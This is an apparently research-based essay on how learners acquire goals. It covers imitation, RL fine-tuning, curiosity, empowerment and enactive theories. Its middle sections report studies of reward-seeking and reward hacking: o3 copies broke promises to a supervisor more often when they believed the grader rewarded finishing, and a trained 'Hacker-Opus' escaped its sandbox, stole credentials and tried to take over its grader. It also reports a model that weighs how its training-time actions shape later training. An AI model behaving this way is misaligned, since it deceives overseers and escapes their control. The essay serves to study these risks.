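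While the instruction was present, it gave the model a goal, and imitation preserved that goal after the instruction's removal. The copies wrote different code when their beliefs changed, so they were not repeating a fixed habit. These results count against the view that a goal has to enter a learner as a reward. The goal still had an outside source, because the researchers chose which runs to imitate. In ordinary pretraining, the goals come from the people who wrote the text, whose own goals came from innate drives if Byrnes is right about the brain.

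### What graded training adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, a grader can often check the answers automatically, as Python did for the Absolute Zero Reasoner. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a common method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25, and training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more probable and those in the other six less probable.

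If all eight answers are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight. Graded training therefore depends on pretraining to make good answers reasonably common, which supports Patel's claim that imitation supplies a useful prior.

| Built-in part | Pretraining | Graded training |
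|---|---|---|
| Interface | Reads tokens and gives a probability for each possible next one | Reads and writes tokens; software may run commands and return the results |
| Learning rule | Change the connections to reduce the loss on each token | Make an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average |
| Inductive bias | The network's design, including a preference for simple patterns | Everything the network learned in pretraining, including any goals it copied |
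| Standard of evaluation | Log loss on text that people wrote | The grader's score |

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that graded training can improve a model even when the rewards don't depend on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its test score rose by about 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, about 24 when they rewarded matching a wrong answer that the model often gave, and about 21 when they assigned rewards at random. The wrong-answer and random rewards did little or nothing for most models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

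The researchers traced much of the difference to pretraining. The Qwen model often worked through a problem by writing Python code, without running it, and its answers were more likely to be correct when it did. Training raised the share of such answers from about 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent, even with false rewards.

Random rewards should favour no answer over another, but GRPO limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, for example to a fifth above or below its starting value. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, but it can reach the lower one at 0.68. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, and the limits block only downward pushes, so it tends to rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, so pushes in either direction can be blocked. The model therefore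 becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write, which helps if those tendencies are good.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggested instead that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributed the gains to particular layers of the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from sources not listed among Qwen's training data. It found that random rewards, combined with limits of this kind, mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are, which it does not consider a replacement for real rewards.

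The objection weakens the result as evidence about reasoning, but it doesn't change the lesson about built-in signals. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the gain came from something the model had already learned in pretraining, whether a habit of writing code or remembered answers.

### A reward does not have to become the goal

Even an accurate reward need not become what the learner pursues. Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and it follows from how the reward enters the training calculation. In simplified form, the update for one answer is

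change in connections ∝ (score − group average) × (direction that makes this answer more probable)

The score sets the size and sign of the change to the network's weights, but it normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced the high-scoring answer, which could be an attempt to solve the problem, a habit that happened to work, or an attempt to get the grader's approval.

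Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which Langosco and others rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it. Collecting the coin and running to the right fitted the training equally well, just as a line and a cubic can fit the same three observations, so the agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned.

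Turner's argument shows that a learner can earn reward without pursuing it, but it doesn't rule out that some learners will pursue it. The agent in the game had no concept of a reward, whereas a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning. It therefore already has the idea of a grader, which graded training can strengthen.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes two behaviors that people often confuse, though a model can do either without the other. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* is working out what will be rewarded and acting on it.

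| | Behaves as intended | Does something unintended for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not think about reward | Solves a coding task as asked | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes |
| Works out what will be rewarded | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice cheating | Writes code that fakes a pass because it expects a higher score |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

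A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues used their invented documents to tell the two apart. They took four saved copies of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They made 36 versions of each copy, with different beliefs about who preferred which style of code, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

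As training went on, the copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their leanings changed much less when two of the other parties conflicted, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then tested something more serious than coding style: whether a model would keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other version, these preferences are reversed.

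| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it might have seemed more trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

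Reward hacking seems to increase this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The researchers also cite Anthropic research that found internal activity representing the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

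For Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew a model could cheat. They called the result Hacker-Opus. In a simulated security test, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key from another company's site and tried to take over the grader. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks. By Ashby's test, Hacker-Opus's behaviour is strongly goal-directed, since it took several routes to the same score. But where there was no clear grader, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task in hand.

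Vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the belief test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its graded training, and did not find the effect. Two days later, Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result comes from one small study of a different model, but it is a reason to doubt that graded training always produces reward-seeking.

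### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to use mathematics from evolutionary biology to work out which details matter. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the *Price equation*, which divides the change in a trait's average value into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait as it is passed on. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.

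Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and that 60 per cent of the polite answers and 40 per cent of the blunt ones are correct. The grader rewards only correctness, so in 100 answers, 30 polite and 20 blunt ones earn a reward. If the next batch resembles the rewarded answers, 60 per cent of it will be polite, up from 50 per cent, even though politeness itself was not rewarded. The equation gives the same increase. The covariance of politeness and reward is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1.

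To test this inside a network, the researchers measured patterns of activity at its twelfth layer and trained only the later layers. A given text therefore always produced the same activity at the twelfth layer, so any change in the average activity there had to come from the model writing different texts. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common over 20 steps of training for correct answers.

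In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a language model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If they all involve one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that suits only that task. If they are split equally among 100 kinds of task, only ten can reinforce each specialised habit, but every round can still reinforce working out what the grader rewards.

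In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be. This prediction is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for a goal that is too narrow. For example, varying the coin's position would teach an agent that running right is not enough.

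### Choosing a signal in the hope of a goal

A designer can't rely only on a signal that measures a goal well to give a learner that goal. The Qwen experiments show that a signal's effect depends on what the learner already tends to do. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this in simple simulations, including a rich-get-richer effect, in which training favours tendencies that are already common. If a model usually solves problems because it was asked to, graded training may strengthen that motive before reward-seeking becomes common. So choosing a model's goal includes choosing the examples it imitates before graded training.

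Even with an accurate grader, training examples cannot separate a model that seeks reward from one that follows the developers' intentions. Moving the coin separates two goals because one of them then earns less, but a reward-seeker that correctly works out what its grader rewards earns full reward every time. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker does better than the model that follows the developers' intentions, so training reinforces reward-seeking. Penalising bad behaviour may also teach the model only that this grader penalises it in this setting. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, therefore asks developers to say whether a change in training is meant to alter a model's actions or its motives, and thinks that nobody can yet predict the effect on motives well.

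One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not strengthen a habit of defying instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, the method reduces the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour, but the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

A language model may also influence how training changes it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that the model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. In the paper's examples, the goals the model was protecting seemed to match its developers' intentions. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving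 well during training.

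## Curious agents and agents that choose their own goals

The learners discussed so far got their goals from designers, graders, ancestors or the people they imitated. Researchers have also built agents that explore without a task, and one recent proposal has the agent pick its own goals. These agents are the best candidates for learning without a standard they did not choose. The usual argument that no learner can do this is a regress argument.

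### The regress argument

Suppose a thermostat could choose its own target, either 20 degrees or 12. It picks 12 because that burns less gas, so it is already using low gas consumption as a standard. It may have chosen that standard because burning less gas lowers the bill, but then it was already using a low bill as a standard. Each standard it chose depended on an earlier one. Since the thermostat has made only a finite number of choices, it must have made the first by a standard it had not chosen.

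The argument assumes that choosing a goal means picking it over another because it does better by a standard the learner already has. A learner that acquires a goal in some other way has not chosen it in this sense.

Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He was attacking the common idea that reason and passion conflict, and that a virtuous person follows reason. As Philosophy Press explains, he held that our passions give us the ends of all our actions and that we use reason to work out how to achieve them. In a later book, he gave the example of a man who says he exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man has no further reason to give. Hume concluded that people must want some things for their own sake.

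### Why a mind needs more than beliefs

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a similar regress in logic. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides must therefore be equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees, but now doubts that the conclusion follows from all three, so Achilles has to add a fourth. The same thing happens with each statement he adds, and months later the Tortoise still has not accepted the conclusion.

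Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to motivation in *Created Already in Motion*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off a train track is "fuzzle", an invented word, and that there is a toddler on the track. The mind will do nothing unless it has a mechanism that turns beliefs of the form "X is fuzzle" into movements. Adding the belief that acting on such beliefs is fuzzle doesn't help, because that is just another belief. Yudkowsky calls the mechanism a *dynamic* and concludes that a mind has to be "created already in motion", because no argument can persuade something that lacks a dynamic, such as a rock.

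A mind doesn't need a second dynamic to make it run the first, because a dynamic is something the mind does, not an instruction it has to read and obey. Similarly, a thermostat's switch closes without needing a written rule that tells it to.

Hume's regress shows that a learner needs at least one goal that it does not derive from another goal. Carroll's regress shows that it also needs a mechanism for acting on its judgments, which more information cannot replace.

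### What the argument leaves open

The regress argument proves only that a learner did not choose its first standard. It does not show that a designer supplied the standard, or that the standard is permanent or good.

A learner could get its first goal by chance or by copying. A thermostat could toss a coin to choose between 12 and 20 degrees, or it could copy the setting of the thermostat next door, much as language models copy goals from text. In either case its makers would not have specified the target, but they would still have had to build in the tossing or the copying, and the mechanism that turns the result into a target. Evolution is a third possible source, since goals can spread through a population without anything choosing them.

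If its design allows, a learner might also replace its first standard and end up with very different goals. For example, a thermostat whose only initial goal is to save gas could adopt 12 degrees as its target, then keep the room at 12 even after gas became free. AERA's designers locked its motivations to prevent such changes.

### Curiosity and its attraction to noise

An intrinsic reward is one that a learner computes from its own state or progress rather than from success at an outside task. A reward for curiosity can be just as innate as a reward for eating, although the word "intrinsic" can suggest that the learner chose it. Barto points out that an animal's body generates all of its reward signals, including the ones that follow food or praise.

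In the simplest kind of curiosity, the agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward equal to the size of its error. This sends it towards things it does not yet understand, such as a new toy, but also towards things nobody could predict, such as static on a television. A blank wall is easy to predict, so looking at it earns little reward.

| | Error on visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
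|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New toy | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

After the first visit, an agent rewarded for errors always prefers the static. One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the error falls. The toy then earns 3, 3 and 2 points, while the static and the wall earn nothing.

Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *From hardware and software to kernels and envelopes*, credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first program of this kind, in 1991. They tried the idea on a four-legged robot with a camera on its head. The robot set the timing and size of each motor's back-and-forth movement, and predicted how the camera's image would change. At first its legs wobbled but it stayed in place, which was easy to predict and therefore uninteresting. After about half an hour, some combination of settings happened to shift it slightly, usually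 backwards. The robot's prediction errors rose, then began to fall as it tried similar movements, so it kept trying them. After about three hours it could usually walk forwards, backwards and sideways, and turn.

The robot's fixed objective was to reduce its prediction errors as fast as possible. Walking turned out to be a good way to do that, though nobody had given the robot that goal. The designers helped by limiting each motor to regular waves, an inductive bias that suits walking.

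Some animals seem to behave similarly. Barto recounts a 1957 experiment in which rats could run around either loop of a figure-eight track. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats seldom switched the other way. William Dember and his colleagues concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that the complexity they prefer rises with experience.

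*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes another remedy for noise. A network learns to guess the agent's action from the views before and after it. The features that help with this are ones the agent's actions affect, so a reward based on them filters out the noise.

Rewarding information instead of error does not always solve the problem. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world could throw a die forever, because it learns from each throw which of six faces is up. The knowledge-seeking version of AIXI avoids this behaviour, but an agent that values only lasting knowledge can run out of things to learn. Once a robot with this fixed objective predicts every movement it can make, it has no reason to prefer one to another.

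### Control and empowerment

Barto disagrees with Schmidhuber about what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber thinks its purpose is to improve an agent's predictions. Barto thinks evolution favoured control, and that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, we can't control the weather, but a forecast helps us stay dry by telling us when to carry an umbrella.

*Empowerment* measures control directly, as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. In symbols, the empowerment of a state *s* is

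*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the next state, *I* is the information each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent that can step in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment in the middle of a room. At the end of a corridor, three of its four moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. There are only two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Static on a television gives it none, because its actions make no difference to the pattern.

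An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids dead ends and ignores noise, but it can get stuck in another way. A dial with 16 positions offers 4 bits of empowerment, twice as much as open floor, so the agent may keep turning the dial forever. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people's addiction to computer games. Two agents can also serve as each other's toys. If one gives a different, predictable reply to each of eight possible messages, the other gets 3 bits from every exchange, even if the messages are meaningless.

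Looking only one step ahead can also hide control that an agent has. Suppose a light comes on only if an agent presses two different buttons in a row. The first press has no visible effect. If the agent chose that button at random and has forgotten which it was, knowing the second press doesn't help it predict the light. Each press alone therefore counts as 0 bits of control, although the two together determine the light and count as 1 bit.

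Belikov doubts that a better reward can stop agents from camping, and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable, an agent that camps too long loses control. It should learn to leave the toy and look for food, although nothing rewards it for eating. Belikov proposes testing this with simulated predators. For comparison, some would have movements unaffected by energy, to check whether the others eat in order to keep control. These experiments have not yet been run. If they succeed, the agent will have acquired a goal that nobody specified, finding food, but only because food serves the fixed goal of empowerment.

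### The maximum occupancy principle

Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues proposed the *maximum occupancy principle* in 2024 to explain behaviour without any reward for particular outcomes. An empowered agent has many options but need not use them, whereas an agent following this principle tries to take as many different paths through future actions and states as it can. Survival matters only because a dead agent has no paths left. In the researchers' simulations, agents looked for food and escaped predators without being rewarded for either.

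Suppose an agent gets 2 bits for each step at which it picks freely among four moves, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it wanders freely forever, it gets 20 bits in total. If it starves after ten steps, it gets only 13. Now suppose there is food three steps away. Walking straight there leaves the agent no choice of moves, so it earns nothing for those three steps. But if one meal kept it from ever starving, it would get 0.9³ × 20, or 14.6 bits. That is more than 13, so the agent should walk straight to the food, even though this makes its moves entirely predictable until it arrives.

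The fixed objective here is variety, which is still a standard of evaluation. Mathematically, it is also a reward, since the agent receives more for taking a less probable action. The result depends on what the designers count as an action. Adding ten buttons that do nothing would raise the value of a free step from 2 bits to 3.8. The principle can also give weight to variety in what the world does, but then the agent is again attracted to randomness.

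### The dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston takes nearly the opposite view, that living things act to keep *surprise* low. The surprise of an observation is its log loss under the creature's model, so it is higher for observations the model considered less probable. Critics asked why such a creature would not find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising.

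Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed this *dark-room problem* in 2012. The reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and evolution has given animals expectations suited to their way of life. An animal whose model predicts regular food, light and movement would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. A fish similarly "expects" to be in water, and acts to stay there.

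The reply works, but only because the innate expectations serve as a standard of evaluation. They resemble the set points of the homeostatic theories, written as probabilities. The expectations that keep an animal alive also have to resist evidence that would correct an ordinary belief. An animal that revised them in the light of experience would get used to the dark and eventually have no reason to leave. In this theory, the fixed objective is low surprise, but what the animal pursues depends on its innate expectations.

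### A simulated fish with a memory of normal swimming

In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) built an agent whose behaviour depends on a fixed expectation of this kind. When experimenters hold a larval zebrafish's head still and show it moving stripes, it swims to keep its position, but its swimming does not affect their motion. The fish eventually gives up and rests before trying again. The researchers looked for an intrinsic reward that would make a simulated fish do the same.

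They first let the agent swim freely in a current, where it learned a model of how swimming changes what it sees. They froze this model and called it an *ethological prior*, meaning a memory of how the animal's normal world works. They then fixed the agent's head in place and let it learn a second model. The two models' predictions differ greatly when the agent swims, because only the first model predicts that swimming will change what the agent sees, and differ little when it rests.

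Their method, 3M-Progress, rewards the distance between the current mismatch and its recent average. For example, suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and the average moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current value at each step. When the agent starts to swim after a long rest, its reward is nearly 1. After 100 steps the average has risen to 0.63, so swimming earns only 0.37, while resting would earn 0.63. Once it has rested for a while, swimming pays more again. (The published formula and setting would give the newest value 99 per cent of the weight, which looks like a slip.)

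Agents with this reward were switching between swimming and resting by 10 million training steps. Agents with four other kinds of curiosity, including prediction error and learning progress, eventually either only swam or only rested. Learning progress fades as a model improves, but the frozen memory keeps the mismatch from disappearing.

Keller and colleagues also compared the agent's network with recordings from about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 *astrocytes*, cells that support neurons and help the fish to give up. They matched each recorded cell with the single most similar unit in the network, and these units accounted for nearly all the activity that was consistent across fish. The match is impressive, but it covers only average activity around one kind of switch in behaviour, which is a small part of what real fish do.

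The study describes the agent as having no external reward, but this is true only of the period when its head was fixed. While it was forming its memory of normal swimming, it was rewarded for holding its position and then resting, so that the memory would cover both. Throughout the experiments, the researchers also penalised effort to encourage the agent to try resting. The fixed objective is therefore a change in mismatch with minimal effort, and earlier training with a designed reward determined what counts as a mismatch.

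### Choosing goals by expected surprise

All these agents have one permanent interest, but people take up new goals throughout their lives, many of them arbitrary. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the example of a man who set a record by cleaning three office windows in 9.14 seconds. The paper proposes an agent that works on two levels. On the lower level, the agent has a goal, which is a state to reach, and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. On the upper level, it picks the goal using a *subjective function*, which scores possible goals according to the agent's own current knowledge.

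Let *V* be the discounted reward that the agent would really get on average by pursuing a goal, and *V̂* its estimate of *V*. Its prediction error at step *t* is

*δₜ* = *Rₜ* + γ*V̂ₜ₊₁* − *V̂ₜ*

This is the reward at that step, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. It is positive when things turn out better than expected. A goal's score, *U*, is the discounted total of the prediction errors that the agent should expect while pursuing it:

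*U* = E[*δ*₀ + γ*δ*₁ + γ²*δ*₂ + …]

Putting in the formula for each error gives

*U* = E[(*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …) − *V̂*₀ + (γ*V̂*₁ − γ*V̂*₁) + (γ²*V̂*₂ − γ²*V̂*₂) + …]

The first bracket averages to *V*. Every estimate after *V̂*₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

where both are measured at the start. This requires that the estimates have some upper and lower limit, so that discounting shrinks the last leftover term to nothing, and that they stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors.

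Suppose a goal is three steps away, γ is 0.9, and the attempt ends when the agent arrives. If it goes straight there, *V* is 0.9³ = 0.729.

| Stage of learning | Estimates at the start, after one step, after two, and at the goal | Prediction errors | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.729 |
| Partly learned | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.17, 0.24, 0.21, 0.10 | 0.629 |
| Mastered | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

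In the middle row, the discounted errors add up to 0.17 + 0.216 + 0.170 + 0.073 = 0.629, which equals 0.729 − 0.1. In the last row, the agent still gets its reward but expects it exactly, so the goal no longer attracts it.

Now suppose the agent can also reach a second goal, six steps away, for which its estimate is only 0.1. The goal's value is 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so *U* is 0.431. An agent that maximised value would always return to the first goal, because 0.729 is more than 0.531, but Gershman's agent goes for the second. It ignores goals it can't reach, because *V* is then 0 and *U* can't be positive unless the agent's estimate is negative.

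Some evidence about people fits the theory. Gershman cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for one higher up the wall. Most took the easy one if an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump if the adult suggested making a game of it. The theory also predicts that people avoid information when their estimates are too high, because the expected surprise is then negative. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid being tested. But children may jump because jumping is fun, and people may avoid a test because they fear the result, so neither finding is strong evidence for this particular formula.

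The framework is also hard to put into practice because the agent does not know *V*. If it did, it would correct *V̂*, and *U* would be 0 for every goal. It has to use its experience with some goals to predict which others will surprise it, and that prediction needs an inductive bias. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

### What remains built in

Gershman's formula prevents an agent that picks its own rewards from rewarding itself for everything. If every state gave a reward of 1, *V* would be 10 everywhere, but *V̂* would soon rise to 10 as well and *U* would fall to 0. However, low expectations raise the score, so an agent that could set *V̂* directly would do best by always expecting the worst. Gershman argues that an agent that slowed its learning to keep the errors large would lose value, but the designers still have to keep the rule that updates *V̂* out of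 the agent's control.

The agent also does not choose the subjective function or apply the standards the designer uses to choose it. Gershman says that any such function is technically as good as any other within the framework, but gives five reasons for a designer to prefer expected prediction error. It leads the agent to a wide range of goals, lets the agent reach them efficiently, uses calculations the agent already makes, is hard to cheat, and does not depend much on how designers describe the agent's situation.

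Gershman notes that one can rewrite any two-level agent of this kind as an ordinary learner whose situation includes its current goal. Picking a goal is then another action, and the agent has one fixed reward, its prediction error. The agent does acquire goals that nobody listed for it, but it picks them all by the same standard, as the regress argument implies it must.

| Built-in part | Kaplan and Oudeyer's robot | Keller and colleagues' fish | Gershman's agent |
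|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Receives camera images and sets the movement of each motor | Receives images and the positions of its joints, and sets the force at five joints | A set of states, a set of actions, and the states that can serve as goals |
| Learning rule | Improve its predictions of the image | Improve its model of the world, and make well-rewarded actions more likely | Adjust each value estimate by the prediction error |
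| Inductive bias | Motors move in regular waves | The design of its networks, and a frozen memory of normal swimming | Goals are states to reach; the rest depends on how designers build it |
| Standard of evaluation | How fast prediction errors fall | Change in the mismatch, minus a penalty for effort | Expected prediction error |

### Norms from staying alive

Supporters of *enactive* approaches to the mind, which treat perception as something a creature does with its body, would say that all three agents are missing something. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes where, on their account, standards come from. A living thing continually produces and repairs its own parts, a process called *autopoiesis*, and it falls apart if it stops. Because it is organised this way, events can go well or badly for it without anyone assigning them a score.

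Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a machine can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it uses its own criteria to do so. They answer no to both questions for supervised learning and for language models. A control system such as a thermostat can measure how far it is from its target, and a reinforcement learner can also evaluate the later effects of its actions, but in both cases people supply the criteria. They think intrinsic rewards reduce this dependence on people, but that no existing system is free of it.

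The enactive account improves on the others in one respect, by explaining why limits matter to an animal but not to a homeostat. It also suggests that a standard does not have to be a signal, a number or a stored target. But the regress argument still applies to it. A bacterium inherited its self-maintaining organisation from the cell that divided to produce it, rather than choosing it, so its standard is built in, and more deeply than a reward signal would be.

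It is also unclear whether self-maintenance is enough to create a standard of success. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but few people would say that it succeeds or fails. Some enactive philosophers answer that an organism must also detect when it is in danger and change what it does. This is reasonable, but it brings back something like Ashby's essential variables and the alarms that protect them, which evolution had to supply. Self-maintenance also doesn't explain why parents risk their lives for their children.

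Rafiee and Sutton also connect goals with generalisation. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an animal's needs determine which resemblances matter to it. This explains well what an animal pays attention to, but it does not determine which of the two heating rules the thermostat should follow, because both rules use the same features and serve the same goal.

Engineers who wanted to build an enactive machine would have to decide what it should maintain. A cell inherits this from ancestors that survived only if they maintained what they needed, but a machine has no such history. Rafiee and Sutton mention the machine's battery, its hardware and the skills it has learned, but leave the question open. The three can conflict, since practising a skill drains a robot's battery and wears out its joints.
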